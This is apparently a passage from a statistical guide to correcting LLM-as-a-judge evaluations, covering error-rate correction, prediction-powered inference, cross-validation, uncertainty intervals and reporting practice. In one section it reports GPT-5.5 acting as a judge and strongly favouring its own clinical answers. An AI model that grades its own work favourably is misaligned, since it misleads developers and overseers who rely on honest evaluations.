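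The fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues has the numbers needed for an example:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge accepted 61.2 of those 72.0, so its sensitivity is 0.85. It rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 that the humans rejected, so its specificity is 0.968. Suppose the same judge now passes 50% of a new system's answers. The estimate is

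(0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818 = 0.57

so about 57% of the new answers are probably correct.

Adding back the judge's offset of about ten points would give 60%. The two results differ because the offset depends on how many of the answers are good. The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows for this, but it assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same for the new system as for the old one. If the judge fails answers for leaving out details, and the new system writes longer answers, the judge's sensitivity could be well above 0.85 and the estimate of 57% would be too high. If the judge passed 90% of the new answers, the formula would give an impossible 106%. This would suggest that the error rates have changed, unless the excess is small enough to be chance.

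Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the judged rate. With the fire-safety judge, a one-point error becomes 1.2 points in the estimate. For the typical judge in AICET's test of programming feedback, J is 0.21, so a one-point error becomes nearly five points.

### How wide the interval should be

A corrected pass rate is uncertain partly because the judge has seen a limited number of answers, and partly because the error rates are themselves estimates from the overlap set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an interval that includes both. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

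√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1) / J

Here p is the judged rate, n is the number of new answers the judge has scored, m0 is the number of overlap answers the panel failed, and m1 is the number it passed.

Suppose the fire-safety percentages came from 200 human-labeled answers and the judge has scored 1,000 answers from the new system. The 95% interval around 57% is then about ±6 points. Treating the error rates as exact would give less than ±4 points. No matter how many more answers the judge scores, the interval can't shrink below ±4.7 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

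In the paper's simulations, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged answers, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested. Intervals around the raw judged rate almost never did, except near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The paper also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, with human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. The intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of the trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is far too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

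According to the paper, an interval less than ten points wide needs about 200 labels, but its example is unusually easy. The judge passes 30% of wrong answers and passed 30% of the new answers, so the estimated true rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. By the same formula, an interval that narrow would need nearly 900 labels if the estimated rate were one third.

A team can narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to include in the overlap set. The paper's rule, which assumes a fairly accurate judge, is

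m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

with the error rates estimated from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. If a judge passes 30% of bad answers, fails 10% of good ones and has passed half of the new answers, the ratio is √3, or 1.73. Out of 200 labels, about 127 should go to bad answers and 73 to good ones. This is harder than it sounds, because the team doesn't know which answers are bad until the experts have labelled them. Choosing answers that the judge failed would turn up bad ones faster, but the labels would then need weighting.

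### When human labels alone do better

If experts are going to label 200 answers, they could label 200 of the new system's answers and report the result without a judge. That estimate requires no assumption about the judge's error rates. At a true rate of 57%, its interval extends about 6.9 points either way, compared with 4.7 points for the fire-safety judge grading unlimited answers. The judge is therefore worth using here if its error rates are the same on the new system's answers.

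A weaker judge would not be. The paper works out the condition for a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, again with unlimited judge scores:

| Share of good answers passed, and of bad answers failed | The corrected judge beats human labels alone when the true pass rate is |
|---|---|
| 85% | never |
| 90% | between 17% and 83% |
| 95% | between 6% and 94% |

The cut-off is an accuracy of about 85.4%. The judge helps least when the rate being estimated is near 0% or 100%, because a few human labels are already enough to estimate it precisely.

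### What has to stay the same

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also claims that its estimator stays unbiased when the new answers differ from the overlap set. The claim is true for one kind of difference, a change in the share of correct answers.

The earlier judge, which fails 10% of good answers and passes 30% of bad ones, has an offset of zero when 75% of the answers are good. If 75% of the overlap set is good but only 50% of the new answers are, the judge passes 60% of the new answers. Subtracting the offset of zero leaves 60%, which is ten points too high. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%.

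Suppose the new set has fewer good answers because its questions are harder, and the judge passes 40% of the bad answers instead of 30%. It passes 65% overall, and the estimator, still using the old error rates, gives 58%. The paper assumes that the judge's verdict depends on whether an answer is correct in the same way in both sets, because teams use the same judge and prompt for both. That reason seems too weak, given how much judges' strictness varies between tasks. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

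The assumption can fail badly when a team compares two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses a method explained below.

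| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | Weighted correction (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's verdicts put it well behind, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the error. The corrected 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, which gave no hint that the sign was wrong. The correction failed because the judge could tell good answers from bad moderately well for Qwen (J = 0.38) but barely for Gemma (J = 0.09). Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence but widened the interval to −64 to +53. The weighted correction got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead.

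Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates. The check is worth doing, but passing it doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. The check also needs human labels for every system, which reduces the savings from sharing.

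### Correcting a graded average

For graded scores, the simplest correction is

corrected average = judge's mean on all cases + mean of (panel − judge) on the overlap set

The last term is the offset with its sign reversed. Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning system. If the overlap set is a random sample of the cases and the judge was not fitted to its labels, the interval is valid in large samples however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes it wider.

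Suppose a judge scores 2,000 of a system's answers, with a mean of 3.1. The panel scores a random 200 of them, with a mean of 3.9, and the judge's mean on those 200 is 3.0. The judge's mean is 0.9 below the panel's on the same answers, so the corrected average is 3.1 + 0.9, or 4.0. This is only 0.1 above the panel's own average. The difference arises because the judge's mean was 0.1 lower on the 200 answers than on all 2,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly worse than the rest.

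With many more judge scores than panel scores, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on how much the gap between panel and judge varies from case to case. If the two have equal spreads and a correlation of r, then

variance of the gaps = 2 × (1 − r) × variance of the panel's scores

The corrected average therefore has a lower variance than the panel's own average only if r is above 0.5. At 0.68, the hospital judges' rank correlation for diagnosis, the variance is 36% lower.

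A judge whose scores vary more than the panel's needs a higher correlation with the panel to make the estimate more precise. In the example from the last section, the panel's spread was 0.9, the judge's was 1.2 and the correlation was 0.6. The correlation would have to exceed 1.2 / (2 × 0.9), or 0.67, so using this judge would make the estimate less precise than the panel's average.

### Giving the judge less weight

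The remedy is to use only part of the judge's adjustment:

corrected average = panel's mean on the overlap set + w × (judge's mean on all cases − judge's mean on the overlap set)

A weight w of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With plentiful judge scores, the best weight is r × panel spread / judge spread, where r is the correlation between judge and panel scores. This weight reduces the variance by a fraction r² compared with the panel's average alone, or 46% for a correlation of 0.68. The method is known as PPI++, and its variance is never higher than that of the panel's average, apart from the error in estimating the weight. In the running example, the best weight is 0.45, so the adjustment would raise the panel's average of 3.9 by 0.045 instead of 0.1.

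The saving is smaller when there are fewer judge-only cases for each panel score. At a correlation of 0.68, it is 42% with ten such cases per panel score and 23% with one.

The best weight is also the least-squares slope, but here it doesn't shrink the differences between systems' averages. The weighted correction starts from the panel's own average for each system and applies the slope only to the chance difference between that system's overlap cases and the rest of its cases. If the panel would give two systems averages of 4.0 and 3.2, the corrected averages will be close to those values at any weight.

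This protection depends on having panel scores for every system. In the hospital study, the method could correct the ward's average but not GPT-5.1's, because GPT-5.1 had no panel scores. Even the ward had 30 panel scores, so a typical gap of about 1.1 points per case would leave an interval of about 0.4 points either way, almost as large as the calibrated lead of 0.44.

If the relationship between the judge's scores and the panel's is curved, a team can fit a curve to estimate the panel's score from each judge score, average those estimates, and then add the mean gap between the panel's scores and the estimates on the system's overlap cases. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated a judge whose three scores corresponded to unevenly spaced levels of quality. Every version of the correction gave valid intervals, and those based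 on a flexible curve were the narrowest. Fitting the curve and measuring the gap on the same few cases can make the interval too narrow, as discussed in the next section.

### How much labelling a judge can save

Because uncertainty falls with the number of panel scores, a smaller variance is equivalent to having more of them. With equal spreads and unlimited judge scores, 100 panel scores do the work of this many:

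| Correlation with the panel | Difference estimator | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 133 |
| 0.68 | 156 | 186 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

A judge with a typical correlation therefore saves a little under half of the labelling. Replacing hundreds of expert scores with just ten plus the judge's scores would require a correlation far higher than most studies find.

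In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit that applies when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, as can happen with new and very capable systems. In that case, an unbiased correction of pass-or-fail scores can improve the estimate no more than doubling the number of human labels would. A slightly weaker result holds when the judge gives graded scores.

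An extreme example shows why a weaker judge helps so little. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and grades a system's answers by comparing them with its own. The system is right on those questions and on half of the others, so its accuracy is 90%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it rejects the system's correct answers and accepts the incorrect ones, so every answer it rejects is correct. If the system's accuracy rises to 95%, the judge's pass rate for it falls from 90% to 85%.

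Real judges rarely perform that badly, but Dorner and colleagues found that they also rarely cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. This happened only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

Results from 2026 are no more encouraging for judging chatbot preferences. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for 10% of the comparisons. They had proved that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and the gap here was enormous:

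| Method | Width of the 90% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| Difference estimator | 35 to 44 |
| Best weight | 27 to 30 |

An interval 96 points wide is of little use, and even the best intervals are unimpressive. Each of the best used only 41 to 49 human votes, but by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have saved no labelling. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so even unlimited verdicts could have cut the variance by only about a fifth, and estimating the weight from so few votes probably added more variance than that.

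In another test, reported in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human preferences. If the preferences split evenly and the judge's errors were balanced, its verdicts would have a correlation of about 0.37 with the human votes. Combining them with 100 human votes would then give an estimate about as precise as 115 human votes alone. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people and using the judge's verdicts mainly in those cases.

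Teams can also try to use fewer labels by choosing each new case based on the results so far, for example by collecting more votes on the pairs of models that are hardest to tell apart. The formulas above don't cover this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in the area assumes a sampling plan that ignores earlier votes, and develops a ranking method that doesn't need this assumption.

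### Reusing labels from older systems

A developer who tests a new model every few weeks may already have human labels for several older ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on AICET's programming-feedback test, uses such labels to correct the judges' verdicts on a model that has no human labels.

The test used 14 models as both writers and judges, producing a table of 196 pass rates. Jain and colleagues assume that each pass rate follows the judged-rate equation, with one true rate for each model as a writer and two error rates for each model as a judge, for a total of 42 unknowns. They search for the values that best reproduce the table, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. To test a new model, the developer adds its row of pass rates and runs the search again.

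Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Jain and colleagues fitted the correction on some of the six and measured its largest error on the others, averaged over every possible split. With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With one, the correction matched the best voting rule, which rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges rejected and was off by at most 2.8 points. With five, the error was 1.2 points. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points.

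The figure of 1.2 makes the correction look better than it is, for two reasons. First, fitting on five of the six models leaves only one for testing, so the "largest error" is the error on that one model. Fitting on one model leaves five for testing, and the largest of five errors will tend to be bigger even if the method is equally good. Second, the six models were very alike, with true rates between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of them and 86.5% for the sixth. Guessing that each model matches the average of the other five, without using the judge, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The correction halves that error, a real but modest improvement.

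The correction also requires a lot of labelling. Jain and colleagues' method needs human verdicts on every piece of feedback a labelled model wrote, which comes to about 5,000 pieces for five models. They estimate that annotating five of the six models took 200 hours. Labelling roughly 250 random pieces from a new model would give an average error close to 1.2 points without any judges, so a developer starting from nothing would need to test about 20 new models before the correction saved any labelling. A developer who already has the labels would save work from the first new model, provided the judges make mistakes about its feedback at the same rates as before.

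## Testing a correction on cases it has not seen

Correcting a judge's scores with a constant shift, least-squares regression or isotonic regression brings the average error to zero on the cases used to fit the correction, even if the scores are random numbers. Zero average error on those cases is therefore no evidence that the calibration worked.

Some offset will remain on new cases. On a five-point scale, a constant correction estimated from 30 cases could easily leave the corrected scores for new work 0.2 points too high or too low on average.

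The typical error also looks smaller than it is. Let p be the number of values the team fits (one for a constant, two for a straight line), n the number of cases, and s the variance of the panel's scores around the best possible rule of that kind. Then, roughly,

average squared error on the fitted cases = s × (1 − p/n)

average squared error on new cases = s × (1 + p/n)

The fitted rule partly follows the luck of its own cases, which lowers the error there and raises it elsewhere. For a straight line, with s set to 1:

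| Cases used for fitting | Squared error on those cases | Squared error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

With 10 cases, the error on new work is 50% higher than the one the team sees. With 300, the difference hardly matters.

For isotonic regression, p is roughly the number of different corrected scores left after pooling. If the hospital judges gave only whole-number scores, each of their curves had at most five levels, fitted to 330 cases, so the optimism was at most about 1.5%. The researchers' five-fold test was good practice, but there was little optimism to detect. Optimism is greater when a flexible curve has few cases for each level. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* labels the figure from an isotonic regression that had memorised its fitting data "not a valid generalization estimate".

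### Four ways to reuse the same cases

A team with 200 expert-scored cases can use them to fit the correction, choose the judge or prompt, and report how well the judge agrees with the panel and how well the systems under test performed. Some of these uses can share the same cases without harm.

Choosing a judge and then fitting its correction on the same cases does no harm by itself, nor does refitting the correction on all the cases after testing, as the hospital researchers did. The final rule uses more data than any of the rules they tested, so it should be at least about as accurate. However, the accuracy reported for it should be the cross-validated figure, not the refitted scores' agreement with the panel.

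A measure of agreement is fair if the team did not use the same cases to choose or fit anything, so the raw agreement of a judge picked in advance needs no adjustment. Correcting the judge's scores with a constant or a line with a positive slope does not change their Pearson correlation with the panel's scores. It does change their offset, typical error and kappa, so the team needs to measure these on cases it did not use to fit the correction.

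The panel's scores on the overlap set also measure the systems under test directly, and the corrected averages in the last section use them for that purpose. A team misuses these scores if it presents the match between calibrated and panel averages on the fitted cases as separate confirmation, because the fitting guarantees that match. It also misuses them if it picks a judge after seeing which one favours its own system.

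Choosing among many judges can inflate agreement much more than fitting a line does. Suppose a team tests ten judges on 100 cases, and each would match the panel 80% of the time in the long run. Chance typically moves each measured rate by four percentage points. If the judges' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, but it will still match the panel on 80% of new cases in the long run. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

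With two candidates and several hundred labels, it can be negligible. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, compared DeepSeek and Claude as judges on 504 responses that one of its authors had labelled without seeing either verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek matched 91.4% of the labels and Claude 90.0%, so the researchers chose DeepSeek. On the 252 responses where the two judges disagreed, the human agreed with DeepSeek three times out of five, which is well beyond chance. The choice looks sound by that one person's standard.

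Researchers can also reuse ratings in a less obvious way, when they sort cases. They often ask whether a judge does as well as people on cases where people disagree. If they use the same ratings to find those cases and to measure human agreement on them, human agreement will look too low, and the judge will look better by comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) avoids this by splitting six raters into two groups of three, using one group's ratings to sort the cases and the other's for the comparison. It averages the results over all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group.

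### Picking the best of 455

*DistressBench*, the benchmark of responses to people in crisis, shows how to measure how much agreement is inflated by choosing the judges that agree best with the experts. The researchers compared all 455 possible groups of three from 15 candidate judges with three clinicians, using 2,908 yes-or-no criteria on 75 conversations, and kept the group with the highest average kappa, 0.732.

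They then tested this way of choosing a group on conversations not used to make the choice. They set one conversation aside, ranked all 455 groups on the other 74, applied the top-ranked group to the one they had set aside, and repeated this for all 75. Kappa on the held-out conversations was 0.726. When they set aside a fifth of the conversations at a time, it was 0.721.

Picking the best of 455 groups had therefore added only about 0.01. The gain was small because the groups overlap heavily (each judge belongs to 91 of them) and because chance has little effect with 2,908 criteria.

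It was much less certain which group was best. With a fifth of the conversations set aside, the procedure picked the original winner only about half the time. The original winner led the runner-up by 0.001 in kappa (95% interval −0.008 to 0.010) and fell to 14th place when the researchers left out the criteria about disclaimers.

Groups with nearly equal agreement can still differ in strictness. The researchers rescored all 25 models with a second group that shared no judge with the first and ranked 308th of 455. Its kappa was almost as high, at 0.718, and it put the models in nearly the same order. But it scored them 4.5 percentage points lower on average. The median model scored 71.4% with the first group and 66.6% with the second. If a developer required 70%, that model would pass with the first group and fail with the second.

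### Keeping the test separate

Cross-validation suits small overlap sets because every case serves as a test case once. But the team has to keep related scores in the same part. If the panel scored five systems' answers to one question, splitting those scores would test the rule on a question that also helped to fit it. Zhu, Xie and Rao had judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, and kept both copies of each pair in the same part for this reason.

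Which cases to keep together also depends on how the team will use the correction. To estimate how well it will work on a system with no panel scores, the team should leave out one whole system at a time. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) does the same with domains in one version of its test, deriving the correction from every domain except the one it will be used on.

The team should also use only the training data to choose the judge, the prompt and the type of correction. In nested cross-validation, it makes these choices and fits the correction on the training parts, then scores the part it left out. It repeats this for each part. The team may choose different judges in different rounds, so the result measures how well the procedure works rather than how good any one judge is. *DistressBench* applied the same idea to its choice of judges.

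A simpler method is to set aside some cases as a final test set, make every decision without them, and then test the correction on them once. If the team rewrites the prompt because of a poor result, those cases have influenced its decisions, and it needs new ones for the next test.

Small test sets give imprecise estimates. With 100 test cases, a measured typical error of 1.0 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.14. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had only 30 scored cases. It used 20 to build examples into the judge's prompt and tested the judge on the other ten, where alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1. Testing on separate cases is the right design, but ten are too few to be confident in an improvement of that size.

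The same paper reports that the judge's bias on completeness shrank from 0.12 to 0.08, as half-point disagreements fell from seven to five. Seven half-point disagreements average 0.12 only over about 30 scores, so this figure may include the 20 cases used to develop the prompt.

### Uncertainty that includes the fitting

Cross-fitting applies the logic of cross-validation to a corrected average. The last section's curve-based correction adds the mean remaining gap between the panel's scores and the corrected ones. If the team measures that gap on the cases it used to fit the curve, the mean is automatically zero and the individual gaps vary too little, so the interval is too narrow. In cross-fitting, the team splits the cases into parts and measures the gaps in each part with a curve fitted on the other parts. This lets the team use every case for both fitting and measuring.

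A bootstrap can also account for the uncertainty from fitting the correction. The team resamples the overlap set with replacement, refits the correction and recalculates the final result, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If the team skips the refitting, it treats the correction as exact. Fiedler resamples the human-labelled cases and the judge-only cases separately and, when comparing two models, keeps their answers to the same question together.

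Ignoring the uncertainty in the offset can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the team estimates the offset from 100 other cases, where the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.1. An interval based only on the 2,000 scores extends 0.04 points either way. Including the uncertainty in the offset widens it to 0.22 points either way.

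*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested such intervals on nearly 5,000 chatbot prompts. The reference scores came from GPT-5 instead of people, so the researchers could collect as many as they needed. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge averages missed the reference value in all 50 trials, mainly because the raw scores were biased. Intervals from a bootstrap that included the calibration and corrected the remaining bias contained the reference value about 95% of the time. When only 5% of the answers had reference scores, uncertainty in the calibration made up about 90% of the total variance.

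### How many judges the labels can support

A team that combines several judges has more parameters to fit. The most flexible rule is a table of the panel's average for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" can produce 3^7, or 2,187, combinations, and most of them will not appear among a few hundred labelled cases.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods, such as averaging the judges' verdicts and fitting one isotonic curve. They used seven judges and four collections of human ratings, and divided the labels into four blocks:

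1. The first block put the judges in order of usefulness.
2. The second fitted the corrections.
3. The third decided how many judges to keep and which method to use.
4. The fourth tested the final choice.

The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though some of the margins were small. Tables usually did better with fewer judges. On a set of news summaries with 800 labels for fitting, a table for all seven judges had an average squared error of 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the number of judges was chosen on the third block, the tables used 2.5 judges on average and had an error of 0.045. Choosing with hindsight on the test block would have given 0.043, because the third block was too small to identify the best option every time.

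Large tables help when the judges' verdicts matter in combination and there are enough labels to learn the combinations. In an artificial dataset where the answer depended on six judges jointly, the table's error fell from 0.224 when it was fitted on 16 labels to 0.061 when there were enough labels for every combination to appear.

For a moderate number of labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest a ratio of 1:2:1 for the first three blocks. With 200 labels, that means 50 for ordering the judges, 100 for fitting and 50 for choosing, not counting any cases reserved for a final test. A team with one judge, one prompt and one type of correction has nothing to choose between, so it can use all its labels for fitting and testing. This is a good reason to keep the list of candidates short when experts are expensive.

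### New kinds of work

Held-out cases show only how well a correction works on similar cases. If people wrote every essay in the overlap set, the held-out essays can't show how well the correction works on essays written by a model, however the set is split.

*BenGER*, the German law benchmark, tested whether a judge could replace one of its five human reviewers. For each reviewer, it compared how close the judge's and the reviewer's scores came to those of the other people who had marked the same solutions, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passed if it succeeded in at least half of these comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini passed on 30 solutions written by people, half of them with AI help, succeeding in three of the five comparisons. It failed on 15 solutions written by models, succeeding in none.

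The judge's average was within half a point of the reviewers' on both sets, on a 100-point scale, so strictness doesn't explain the failure. The correlation between its scores and the reviewers' mean score fell from 0.76 to 0.64, so it was less accurate about which of the models' solutions were good. Raising or lowering all its scores by the same amount could not have fixed that.

The failure is less conclusive than a score of zero out of five suggests. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the models' solutions. For two of the five reviewers, the judge's scores were closer to the other reviewers' scores more often than the reviewer's own were, but there were too few solutions for this to count as a success. Even the pass was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 15% to 95% for the share of reviewers the judge could match. The result is a reason to collect more scores on model-written work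 before relying on the judge to grade it.

Another judge in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, shows what one pooled correction leaves behind. It scored people's solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' mean and models' solutions 18.2 points above it. The difference is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a team pooled the 45 solutions and subtracted the average offset of 10.6 from every score:

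| Solutions written by | Number | Offset before | Offset after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | +6.8 | −3.8 |
| Models | 15 | +18.2 | +7.6 |
| All | 45 | +10.6 | 0 |

The overall offset is now zero, but Gemini still favours the models by 11.4 points, as before. In a comparison with law students, the models would therefore score 11 points higher than they would under the human reviewers' grades. Ordinary cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because each part of the data would contain both kinds of solution and the errors would still roughly cancel. Fitting a regression line or an isotonic curve wouldn't remove the bias.

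Correcting each judge by its own offset can improve agreement between judges. In *BenGER*, six judges scored about 180 model-written solutions, and the pass rate ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the judge. Removing each judge's measured offset narrowed the range to 46% to 62%, but 16 points is still a wide range for a pass rate.

### A judge that preferred its own answers

Judges can also treat particular systems differently. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the physicians saw two at a time without knowing which system had written them. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

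The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities they rated, including accuracy and completeness. As a judge, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its ranking of the four systems and the physicians' was −0.20, compared with 0.47 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. Combining the three judges did not solve the problem, since the correlation was still negative, at −0.07.

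These correlations are rough, because four systems form only six pairs and one swap changes tau by a third. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. OpenEvidence, whose tool they ranked first, ran the survey and paid them, although the researchers were independent of it and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The judges usually agreed with the physicians on the best system, so they might have worked well for a buyer who wanted only the winner, but a developer who used GPT-5.5 to measure their own system's weaknesses would have been badly misled.

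Other judges, including those in the hospital study, have shown little or no such preference. *DistressBench* rescored 11 models, each without the judge from its own maker. Their scores fell, but removing a judge lowers every model's score because the remaining two must then agree before a criterion counts as met. None of the 11 lost over 0.2 percentage points more than models from unrelated makers did. Self-preference therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

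Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that all their judges favoured model-written hospital discharge summaries over human-written ones. This claim needs caution because the evidence comes from verdicts that changed when the two summaries swapped places. A judge whose choice changes has picked the same position both times, so the pattern shows a preference for whichever summary came first and is weak evidence of a preference for model-written text.

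### Checking each system separately

Researchers found the same problem with older automated metrics. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) found signs that a metric's error rates varied between systems and concluded that they need to be estimated separately for each system. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) measures this variation in machine translation. It converts the metric's scores to the human scale, calculates how much the converted scores overrate or underrate each system, and takes the difference between the two extremes. Treating people and models as two systems gives a difference of 11.4 points for Gemini's scores on the law solutions.

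Some difference between systems' errors will appear by chance, since each error is an estimate. The 2024 paper therefore also splits one system's ratings into groups and measures how much the errors differ between them. If the errors of two systems differ no more than those of two groups from the same system, there is no evidence that the metric treats the systems differently.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends a similar check before applying an old correction to a new system. The team collects reference scores for a small sample of the new system's answers and tests whether the average gap between those scores and the grader's corrected scores is zero. In the paper's experiment, a correction fitted on one system worked well on three others. It failed on a system that the researchers had instructed to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. If the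 correction fails the test, the paper advises fitting a new one or not reporting a level for that system.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a sample of 30 can miss an error of up to about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. An error of that size may be acceptable when the systems being compared are two points apart, but not when they are 0.3 apart.

Skipping the check can be worse than leaving the scores alone, as Fiedler's biology comparison showed.

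### What a report should state

Many evaluations still omit the basics. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, they typically publish the judged rate without any interval. Readers need enough information to see what the correction changed and how far to trust it:

- **Raw and calibrated results** for every system, with the rule that connects them. If the ranking or the gap between two systems changed, the report should say so.
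- **The overlap set**: how many cases and experts, which systems the cases came from, and how the team selected them. A set chosen for low scores or disagreement needs weighting.
- **Everything the team tried** on those cases, including the number of judges, prompts and corrections. A kappa of 0.73 means more for the only judge tested than for the best of fifty.
- **Held-out error**, with the offset and typical error for each system or kind of work, and a note of what the team kept together when it split the cases.
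- **An interval that includes the calibration**, from a formula or from a bootstrap that repeats the fitting.

It also helps to test whether the main conclusions depend on the judge. *Damage Predicts Recovery* rescored every model with Claude. The scores rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, but every significant difference it had reported stayed significant and kept its direction. In contrast, when Pakull and colleagues replaced their experts with judges, the winner changed in 42% of comparisons between two texts.

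A report can cover all this in one paragraph if the correction is simple. In the last section's example, a judge scored 2,000 of one system's answers and the panel scored a random 200 of them. If the gaps between their scores had a standard deviation of 1.1, the report could read: "The judge's raw average was 3.1 out of 5. We chose the judge and prompt before collecting any panel scores. On 200 randomly selected answers, the judge averaged 0.9 points below the panel, so we added 0.9 to its average. The calibrated average is 4.0, with a 95% interval of 3.85 to 4.15, including the uncertainty in the correction. In cross-validation, the typical error for a single answer was 1.1 points, so these scores should not be used to grade individual answers."
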